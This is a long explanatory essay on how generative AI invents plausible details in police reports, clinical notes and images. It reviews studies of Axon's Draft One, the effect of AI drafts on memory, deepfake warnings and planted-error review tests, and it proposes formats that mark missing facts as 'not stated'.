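Axon, which makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of body cameras in the United States, introduced Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes body camera audio, and a version of the model behind ChatGPT rewrites the transcript as a narrative police report. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who used a police dog to search for suspects for nearly an hour. The software drafted his report in eight seconds.

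Because Draft One doesn't use the video, the draft leaves out anything the officer saw but didn't mention. Some officers now describe events aloud for the microphone. This gives the model more detail, but it can also lead the draft to state an officer's interpretation as fact. For example, a recording of an officer shouting "stop resisting" doesn't show that anyone resisted.

Noisy audio leaves more gaps. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that Whisper, the speech-recognition model that invents text in silences, did well on routine traffic stops but missed key details or repeated phrases in chaotic scenes, where an exact account often matters most. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Murphy and O'Brien that Draft One worked poorly in the city's noisy bar district.

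An Axon manager said the company turns down the model's "creativity dial" to keep it to the facts. If this means reducing randomness, it should prevent some strange inventions but not typical ones. Police1 warns that AI reports rely on stock phrases such as "the subject was evasive", which are conclusions rather than observations.

Draft One also inserts prompts for the officer to fill in. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes "INSERT any final instructions or safety advice given to the driver". A visible blank is much better than invented advice. But like a leading question, the prompt implies that the officer gave some, and a hurried officer may write down what they usually tell drivers. The prompts also can't flag a problem that the model fails to detect, such as a misheard name.

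Officers have to edit or delete the prompts before they can continue. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), departments can also switch on a setting that puts obvious errors in every draft, to make officers read it. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tested Draft One with six deputies and considered this setting essential, but the setting reduced the time savings so much that the office decided not to buy the product. Police in nearby Heber City were testing Draft One with the setting off, and the chief said he hadn't known about it.

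### A frog and an absent officer

In December 2025, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that AI had written that a Heber City officer turned into a frog. A sergeant said the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department had just begun testing a product called Code Four alongside Draft One.

The story's details are uncertain. The Park Record reports that the Heber City chief had told a similar story in late October, heard from his son-in-law, about a West Jordan police officer and a *Harry Potter* film. In both versions, the software treated dialogue from a screen as part of the incident. Any reviewer would notice a frog but could easily mistake a line about a knife from a television crime drama for a suspect's words.

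In September 2024, Daniel Clark of the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Washington state told Seattle-area police that the office would not accept any report narrative written with AI. His memo, which GeekWire published in full, mentions an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who wasn't at the scene. An officer who misses such an error certifies a false report under penalty of perjury. Draft One kept no copy of its draft, so the officer couldn't later prove that the software had made the mistake, and prosecutors might have to disclose the false statement to defence lawyers in other cases.

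Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the transcript, that the company had adjusted the model to minimise speculation, and that an officer must review every report. These are real safeguards, but a transcript can mislead the model even when it doesn't speculate about the scene. For example, the transcript may contain the name of an officer who only spoke over the radio.

### Time saved and accuracy

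Police departments want the software mainly because it saves time. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Heber City's police chief said that officers could finish a report in about ten minutes instead of an hour, and that the AI reports were better than the ones officers had written themselves. Axon advertises that Draft One halves the time spent writing reports, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

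Independent evidence doesn't support these figures. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a New Hampshire police department. Officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than those without it. Techdirt reports that editing used up the time the software saved, although officers felt they were working faster. Adams told KQED that the trial covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Newer versions may do better, but the officers' mistaken impression is a good reason to distrust testimonials about speed.

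Adams and other researchers then asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from the trial without telling them which involved AI. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, says officers wrote 20 of the reports with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

This result is only suggestive. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the researchers compared six qualities, and six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about 26% of the time. The AI reports scored lower on all six, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many errors they contained. A better test would have reviewers check the finished reports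 against the video.

Experienced managers couldn't tell which reports involved AI. They approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI was involved, so their doubts about accuracy did not make them reject more of the AI reports. The ACLU nevertheless concludes that AI's polished writing doesn't fool these managers.

Supporters can fairly point out that officers also make mistakes and write in clichés. According to Jotwell, human reports on the same type of incident often sound alike because officers reuse standard text and change the names and dates. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told Murphy and O'Brien that it was an open question whether human or AI reports were more reliable. Accuracy matters in either case because the report may be the only official account of an incident, and it influences pretrial detention and plea bargains (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion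 and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*).

### Remembering the draft

Gilmore praised his draft for including another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. The detail may well have been correct, and an investigator would want it. But in Draft One's standard acknowledgement, the officer confirms that the report accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events", and Gilmore didn't recall the colour until he read the draft. By the time of a trial, an officer in this position might sincerely remember hearing it, or even seeing the car.

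A video can affect an officer's account in the same way. In an experiment at the University of Sydney (2020), 97 students wore chest cameras while watching a simulated theft in virtual reality. After seeing the footage, one participant removed every detail about a drug deal from their statement to match it. An AI draft may be riskier than video because it adds the model's interpretation to what the camera recorded.

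Research on other kinds of writing suggests that officers may also lose track of which parts of a report came from them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who wrote with AI were worse at remembering whether an idea or text came from them or from the model. The effect was strongest when they mixed their own work with the model's, as an officer does when editing a draft.

Researchers have tested the danger only indirectly. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired their memory of the incident. Looking for errors and watching body-camera footage both reduced the harm. The journal abstract calls these safeguards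 "largely effective", but the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), says they gave only partial protection.

These participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was at the scene should have a stronger memory to check the draft against, but may also have been frightened or busy, and may write several similar reports in a shift. No published experiment appears to have tested officers who attend an event, read an AI draft and later testify. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that the draft can change an officer's memory, because leading questions and edited photographs change other witnesses' memories.

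### Disclosure and the missing first draft

The digital-rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that the text generated by Axon's Draft One disappeared once the officer copied it into the police database and closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained the choice to police: "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, the officer and the AI, so a court may need to know which one wrote a disputed sentence.

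California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when AI has written all or part of a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. Fluent Nonsense's *The Paperwork Revolution* says that the disclosure must appear on every page. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report.

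Elsewhere, a department may be able to switch the disclosure off. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) describes a Mother Jones investigation that found many departments were not disclosing their use of the software. Even a simple label makes the reports easier to find. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which required one, could find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't list theirs.

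A label identifies a report that needs checking, but only the first draft can show which words came from the software. Investigators also need the recording to find out whether anybody said those words.

### Own account, then draft, then source

Before they read an AI draft or watch the footage, officers should write or dictate a short account of what they remember, noting what they didn't see or can't recall. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends a similar two-step procedure for body-camera video. Some officers fear that any inconsistency between this account and the footage will damage their credibility (Anderson, 2025). A department can reduce this risk by keeping the first account unchanged and letting the officer add a separate, dated explanation after watching.

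The software can then produce its draft, and the officer can compare the two. Anything that appears only in the draft should be removed or attributed to its source. Gilmore's report could have said that another officer mentions the car's colour on the recording, and given the timestamp. The detail would still help detectives find the car, and nobody would later mistake it for Gilmore's own memory.

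Lawyers can work in the same order. A client should describe the events in their own words before seeing a draft, and the lawyer should ask about a missing date or sum instead of letting the model supply one. For legal research, the lawyer should read each decision before building an argument on it. In both professions, the file should contain the original account, the first AI draft, the final document and whatever the model worked from. A department that bought the software to save an hour per report won't welcome the extra work, but if the New Hampshire trial is typical, the software may save little time anyway.

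## How well disclaimers and human review work

Organisations that use generative AI mostly guard against false specificity by attaching a disclaimer for the people who will see the output, or by having a professional check it first.

A disclaimer works only if readers notice it, believe it and then discount the right details. A reader who believes Goodyear's notice that the picture "does not depict a real person" still doesn't know whether the witness reported the moustache or ChatGPT added it.

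### Noticing the label

In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) randomly divided 1,533 Americans into three groups. One group read a call for climate action, another also saw a realistic AI image of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, and the third saw both, with the image labelled "created by artificial intelligence". When the researchers asked the third group where the image had come from, 34 people (about 7%) did not identify it as AI-generated. Some may have missed the label and others may not have believed it.

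People scrolling through Facebook probably miss labels more often than paid participants looking at a single message. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds. They point out that real warnings are often subtle, so real warnings may work less well than the ones in experiments.

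A label in a caption can also disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or reposts only the picture. Later viewers then see no label, like Bünzli and Eppler's second group. In that group, 148 people, or roughly three in ten, took the study's image for a photograph, even though it had the dramatic lighting typical of AI images at the time. A label printed inside the picture is harder to lose, but anyone can still crop it out.

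### Believing the label

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official who seems to admit to taking a bribe while in a bar. In their first experiment, 75 people watched it after reading that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, 52 of them (69%) said they thought it was a deepfake. The figure was 82% in a second experiment and 60% in a third, which used a vegan influencer's fake confession to eating meat.

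Most of the people who thought the video was fake cited something they had seen for themselves, such as a visual defect. Only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. This suggests that labels on filled-in details may work poorly, because an invented chin or repayment date usually has no visible defect to back up the label.

### The continued influence effect

The *continued influence effect* occurs when information keeps shaping people's judgement after they learn that it is false. It differs from the misinformation effect in that the person's memory may be accurate. Someone can remember that a moustache was invented and still feel that a man with one fits the appeal better.

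In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 54% of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In a control group that watched a version with slot-machine noise covering the admission, only 12% did so. In the later experiments, 45% and 50% of those who accepted a warning still relied on the fake confession.

The second and third experiments also included real videos of an actor reading the same script. The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty because of the video. The general warning only reminded people that deepfakes exist, while the specific warning identified the video as a deepfake, even when it was real.

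| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Warnings clearly helped. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated the official's guilt at 2.14 on average, while those who got the specific warning rated it at 0.62. The control group averaged −0.29, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. This estimate is rough because each group in that experiment had only 34 to 48 people.

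The scenarios were fictional, which may have exaggerated the effect. Participants who knew nothing else about the official may have assumed that the researchers included the confession for a reason. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

In each of two experiments by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run crash, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. Most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman said she had seen the politician driving. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered guilt ratings, but they were still higher than among people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the woman had fraud convictions, but this and the warning together only halved the video's effect.

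One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened. The warning discredits the answer to who was driving without replacing it, so people return to that answer. A police appeal creates a similar gap, because a viewer who learns that the face is partly invented still has no other face to look for.

Labels may do even less to limit an image's emotional effect. Bünzli and Eppler's images raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not they carried a label. The label did, however, lower trust in the sender by 0.6 points. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which American and Dutch viewers doubted deepfakes of politicians but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Similarly, if a model added a menacing expression to a suspect's face, viewers might think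 less of the suspect even if they doubted the image.

### When warnings help

Standard chatbot disclaimers seem to do very little. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), 603 Americans read either a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics or an unrelated one. Some readers of the one-sided article then saw ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the article's claims. Others first read a longer explanation of why AI produces biased or invented content. They trusted AI less in general but relied on this article just as much.

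A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced people's reliance on the article, but only people who received both the explanation beforehand and the correction afterwards gave answers that did not differ significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading claims. Knowing that AI makes mistakes apparently doesn't help readers much if they can't tell which claims are wrong.

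Warnings before exposure can work on their own if they teach people what to look for. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Iles and colleagues with 854 women, some of whom read about five common features of misinformation before seeing false claims about breast-cancer screening. The claims had less effect on the attitudes and intentions of the women who had read about these features. But this works only if misinformation has recognisable features, and an invented date in a legal declaration looks the same as a real one.

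Correcting individual items has worked better. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 people 20 false headlines with AI images and 20 true ones with real photographs. People believed a false headline more when they found its image more realistic, by about 0.36 points for each extra point of realism on a ten-point scale. The researchers then labelled every headline true or false, and average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13 out of 10. After that, the realism of the image made no significant difference.

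This is encouraging for photorealistic images, but the researchers had asked people to use the labels when they answered. The result shows that people could apply a correction when asked to, but the false headlines may still have influenced them. Close attention to the images may also help a little, since a separate group who hadn't first rated the images' realism and value as evidence believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41).

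Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning lowered guilt ratings for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. If a police department put "may contain AI" on every photograph, people could also doubt its genuine camera stills.

Leaving out the label also carries a risk. In Bünzli and Eppler's study, people who suspected an unlabelled image was AI-generated, or weren't sure, were less willing to make sacrifices for the climate than people who had seen only text (4.3 against 4.8 out of 7). People who saw the label averaged 4.6, which did not differ significantly from the text-only group. The suspicious or unsure people may have been more sceptical to begin with, but an organisation that expects people to find out an image is AI-generated still has good reason to label it.

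### Why plausible errors are hard to catch

Professional reviewers usually know the subject and can often compare the output with its source. But models tend to fill gaps with typical details, so the wrong details are often ones an expert would expect.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient's record. The summary said that a doctor had increased a diabetes medicine because the patient's condition was getting worse, which is a common reason for increasing it. The full record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the previous one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A clinician caught the error by reading the record, but someone with only the summary would have had no reason to question it. The reviewers also found 12 inaccuracies in summaries by clinicians and 11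 in those by AI.

Sometimes reviewers have only their memory to check against, and a doctor who signs notes at the end of the day may not remember whether the third patient said "yesterday" or "last week".

The draft can also *anchor* readers, keeping their judgement close to what it says. A doctor who writes a note from scratch has to decide what belongs in it, but one who starts from a draft may only check whether anything looks wrong. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports that participants raised this concern. One note in that study described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. A psychiatrist who reads that word first may interpret the rest of the consultation to fit it.

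Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a case cited in an AI draft, but has to redo the research to discover that the draft missed a controlling decision.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can test human review by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the error was a false statement or an omission.

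Many errors would still get through with a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches a third of the errors, the two together miss 44%. If each catches a quarter, they miss 56%. The real miss rates would probably be higher, because an error that seems plausible to one doctor is likely to seem plausible to another.

People do better on some other tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also cites a study in which clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone, and found 61.8% on average. Individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%, so a department can't assume that every reviewer matches the average.

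Automation bias has been easiest to measure in medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

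| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the mammogram itself in front of them, so access to the source is not enough if the reviewer has already accepted the answer. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't include unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving performance. The researchers also chose the error rate, and rating a mammogram takes more judgement than checking a date against a transcript.

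### How carefully professionals check in practice

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used chatbots at least weekly for clinical documents. These users said they checked about 70% of the drafts line by line, and 64% of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. The more they trusted AI's accuracy, the fewer drafts they tended to check. The survey can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who rarely check see fewer errors that would make them distrust it. Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they work.

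There is also evidence that clinicians don't simply accept what a model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the rest. A few kinds of subtle error, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were more common in the drafts clinicians used. That would be worrying if it held up, but the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts.

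### Giving reviewers the source and enough time

Human review can remove most errors under good conditions. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition mistakes are often easy to notice, because a misheard word may make no sense in its sentence. Language models' inventions read fluently, so reviewers would probably catch fewer of them.

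Careful editing also takes time. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half on drafts. A clinic that relies on review as a safeguard has to schedule this time.

Reviewers may find more errors if they list the important facts before they read the draft. This method helped AI reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of prompting a model to score clinical notes against a transcript. The models scored a note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

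Even so, one version of this method caught only 52% of the commercial scribes' notes with known omissions. It also flagged 22% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Software like this can point a human reviewer to likely gaps, but a note that passes still needs checking. Nobody appears to have tested the same method on the doctors in these studies, though it resembles the advice that police officers write their own account before reading an AI draft.

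### General notices, marked details and source links

A label can apply to a whole document, to individual details, or to the connection between a detail and its source.

| Type of label | What the reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice, such as "AI-generated" | Some details may be invented | It doesn't identify them |
| Mark on each doubtful detail | Which details to doubt | An invented detail without a mark looks confirmed |
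| Link from each detail to its source | Where to check the detail | Somebody has to follow the link, and it can't reveal omissions |

Suppose a picture of a suspect shows ten features. The witness reported four, each 90% likely to be right, and a model filled in the other six, each 40% likely to be right. The average is 60%, so a viewer who sees only a general disclaimer can do no better than treat every feature as 60% reliable. A man who matches only the six invented features will then seem a better fit than a man who matches only the four reported ones. If the picture marked the invented features, the viewer could see that the second man is the one worth calling the police about.

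The evidence for marking details is indirect. It comes mostly from studies like Guo and colleagues', in which corrections to individual headlines worked well, and from the finding that ChatGPT's general notice did not change how people reasoned. Marking can backfire. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues cite research on the *implied truth effect*, in which warnings on some false items lead people to assume that items without a warning are accurate. If a clinical note contains five invented details and the software marks four, a doctor may trust the fifth more than if it had marked none.

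Source links avoid some of this risk because the reader can check the detail instead of relying on the software to assess it. But a link shows only that a related passage exists. For the thumb splint that a scribe wrongly recorded, a link could lead to the clinician's first suggestion, and the reader would have to keep listening to hear the correction. Checking 30 linked statements at ten seconds each takes five minutes. A busy reviewer could start with statements that have no link and those that affect treatment, such as allergies and doses.

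In a police appeal, printing the witness's description beside the picture can show viewers which details to trust without marking each one. A viewer who reads "thick brown moustache, glasses, didn't see his chin" knows to take the moustache and glasses seriously, but not the chin.

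## Instructions and formats that leave gaps visible

Labelling and review address invented details after a model has produced them. An organisation can also change what it asks an existing model to produce, and a short instruction sometimes makes a large difference.

### A short added instruction

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two of the smaller models three-part questions with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one question, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score they need and whether an average of 70% is enough. Some of the material made a wrong guess easy. For example, it might state that a migrant pays a health surcharge and that the family has the same entitlement, without explaining what the surcharge pays for. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

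The first prompt presented the text as reference material. The second also told the model to answer only from that material and to identify any part of the question the material did not cover.

| Share of parts with each error | Claude Haiku 4.5, before / after | Llama 3.1 8B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about an uncovered part | 71% / 0% | 90% / 6% |
| Added an unsupported claim to a covered part | 25% / 2% | 26% / 8% |
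| Withheld an answer the material contained | 0% / 0% | 1% / 7% |

The instruction nearly eliminated gap-filling, but it also made Llama withhold some answers it could have given.

This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi and each run five times. The uncovered parts came from 25 of the cases. If a model tends to treat a case the same way every time, the 0% comes from about 25 trials and is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, including its own. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, it found that they made claims about 2% and 9% of the uncovered parts after the instruction. It also found unsupported additions to 17% and 19% of covered parts, far more than Haiku had found.

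Most of these additions made the material sound stronger than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5. Mohammadi also cites Setiawan's study of small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models, including some of the largest, 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of clinical guidelines. They told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, using only those sections. The researchers found full support somewhere in the sections for 92.7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's. The remaining claims were not necessarily invented, because the researchers did not search for support for every claim.

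Larger models also overstated the strength of some recommendations, in 40 of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims with an attached quotation and 14 of GPT-5.4's 527. But the researchers designed the questions to be answerable from the guidelines, so the study doesn't show how often these models supply an answer when the guidelines lack one.

A similar instruction helped much less on a longer task, Renze's memoir. GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 entries from real records, and 50 of them still failed the audit. The evidence comes from one person's book, but it suggests that an instruction to leave gaps works poorly when the format has no place for them.

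### One dictation, two notes

Suppose a doctor dictates these 38 words after a telephone consultation:

> Phone call with a woman in her fifties. Cough for a few weeks, worse at night. Tried an inhaler, which helped a bit. No fever. Might need a chest X-ray if it doesn't settle. I'll call her again.

A model that fills every gap might produce this note, which contains the kinds of error that Fox and colleagues found in commercial scribes:

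> Telephone consultation. 54-year-old woman with a three-week history of dry cough, worse at night. Salbutamol inhaler gave partial relief. No fever, breathlessness or chest pain. Non-smoker. No known drug allergies. On examination, lungs clear. Continue salbutamol, two puffs as needed. Chest X-ray ordered. Telephone review in two weeks.

The organisation could instead use an instruction like this one, after testing it on its own dictations:

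> Use only the dictation. Keep the doctor's words for times and amounts. List inferences separately, with the words they are based on. Write "not stated" for any required item that is missing. Don't turn a possibility into a decision.

The note would then look like this:

| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| Given | Phone call. Woman in her fifties. Cough for "a few weeks", worse at night. Tried an inhaler, which helped "a bit". No fever. Chest X-ray possible if the cough doesn't settle. Doctor will call again. |
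| Inferred | No physical examination ("phone call"). Cough still present ("if it doesn't settle"). |
| Not stated | When the cough began; whether it is dry; name of inhaler; dose; whether to continue it; breathlessness; chest pain; smoking; allergies; date of next call. |

Counting each fact that could be true or false on its own gives these totals:

| | Complete note | Note with visible gaps |
|---|---|---|
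| Assertions the dictation supports | 8 | 11 |
| Marked inferences | 0 | 2 |
| Unmarked, unsupported assertions | 13 | 0 |
| Items marked "not stated" | 0 | 10 |

Twelve of the 13 unsupported assertions are filled-in details. The other is the X-ray order, which turns a possibility into a decision. The second note also keeps three facts that the first lost: the approximate age, the vague duration and the condition attached to the X-ray.

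The totals depend on the counting rules. The rubric in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* allows a note to expand "lungs clear" into several specific normal findings, because doctors write that way by convention. If this doctor had examined the patient and dictated those two words, the note could have listed three normal findings and none would have counted as an error.

### Fields that accept "not stated"

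A gap is easier to notice when the note marks it than when a sentence is simply missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that clinicians who review AI notes may overlook a missing fact more easily than an error they can see. The second note shows that nobody recorded allergies, so the doctor can ask about them in the next call.

An instruction to leave gaps visible should apply to each item separately. The test prompt in *RefusalBench* (2025) tells models to return only a refusal code if the passages don't support a complete answer. This makes answers easy to score, but a clinic that used the same rule would lose a whole note because one inhaler wasn't named. The approach in a sample prompt from *Humains-Junior* (2025) would suit the clinic better. When asked for Germany's population and GDP, the model gives the population and says the material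 doesn't include the GDP.

Allowing a model to leave a field empty may not stop it from guessing. In the test with invented microbes, the prompt allowed "NA", but a third of responses named a category anyway. A stricter form could start with "not stated" in every field and accept a replacement only if the model quotes the input text that supports it.

Wrongly marking information as missing is also dangerous. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy but the note lists allergies as "not stated", a reader may think that the software checked and found nothing. Clinics should therefore compare a sample of "not stated" entries with the recordings.

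A doctor who sees ten items marked "not stated" in every note may stop reading them, or may stop asking about smoking because the form no longer requires an answer. A short list of required fields reduces this risk. Allergies and medicines are sensible fields to start with, since Fox and colleagues found that errors were concentrated there. Separate labels for "not asked", "patient didn't know" and "inaudible" also help, because each calls for a different response.

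### A source passage for every statement

A link lets the doctor check "worse at night" against the dictation in seconds. Software can also confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but confirming that it supports the claim is harder. In the example, the false statement "Chest X-ray ordered" could link to the real words "Might need a chest X-ray".

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They first asked models to back each claim with a short exact quotation, then asked for one that supported every point in the claim. An AI judge, which agreed well with two human checkers, assessed how well the quotations supported the claims.

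| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

One of Claude Opus 5's answers included the claim that a woman should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation supported the aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. For the larger models, most of the missing support was elsewhere in the supplied sections, so the gap came more from poorly chosen quotations than from invention.

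The changed instruction raised the share of cited claims fully supported by their quotations by 11.3 percentage points on average. It also made quotations about 27% longer, which gives reviewers more to read. The change is easy to make, but even GPT-5.4 still left about one claim in eight without full support.

Links can't help with the "not stated" items, because no passage shows that the doctor didn't mention smoking. A reader has to check those items by reading or searching the whole source, which is easy with 38 words but slow with a 20-minute consultation.

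### A question before the draft

Software that finds a gap in a draft note could ask the clinician a question, such as "Which inhaler is she using?", instead of only marking the gap. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify why AI drafts of notes from 3,000 real visits lacked facts found in the reference notes. A short question to the clinician could supply about 47% of the missing facts, mostly examination findings and measurements that nobody had said aloud. Another 33% were in the patient's existing record, so software should look there for the inhaler's name before interrupting the doctor. It should then show the entry's date, because the patient may have changed inhalers since.

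The researchers then tested software that wrote a draft, asked up to five questions and updated the draft after each answer. A model that could see the reference note answered in place of a clinician. On real visits, the share of reference facts that appeared in the notes rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%, and the first question produced 1.3 of those 1.9 percentage points. The share rose more, from 67.7% to 74.0%, in one set of transcripts in which the researchers had replaced details with vague phrases such as "same as last time". Real clinicians may give less useful answers than a model that can see the reference note.

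About 8% of the question rounds for notes made the note worse. Across notes and billing codes, many harmful questions were about something the draft or transcript had already settled. Often the answer added nothing, but the model rewrote its output anyway and introduced errors. Other harmful questions demanded detail that the consultation had never settled. For example, "Is the cough dry or productive?" could lead a doctor who never asked the patient to pick the likelier answer. "Did she tell you whether the cough is dry?" makes it easier for the doctor to say that she didn't.

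Asking the doctor about gaps before drafting the note avoids some rewriting, and the doctor answers without having seen an invented detail. But the software may not be able to identify which gaps matter until it tries to complete the note. It can solve this by checking the required fields first and showing the doctor only the question.

Users may still switch the questions off. Cohen and colleagues note that physicians already find documentation queries a burden, and the sheriff's office in Summit County rejected Draft One after a safeguard took up too much of the time the software saved. A clinic could limit the software to one question per note, about something that affects treatment, and offer "don't know" as an answer. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, simple yes-or-no and recall questions gave nearly all the benefit for notes. If the doctor skips the question, the field should remain "not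 stated".

### Several candidates, or one range

Generating several outputs can show a reader which details vary. But the ten items missing from the dictation would produce 1,024 possible notes even if each had only two plausible values. A doctor who receives three complete notes may also choose the one that sounds best and approve its guesses, whereas "Inhaler not named" conveys the uncertainty in three words.

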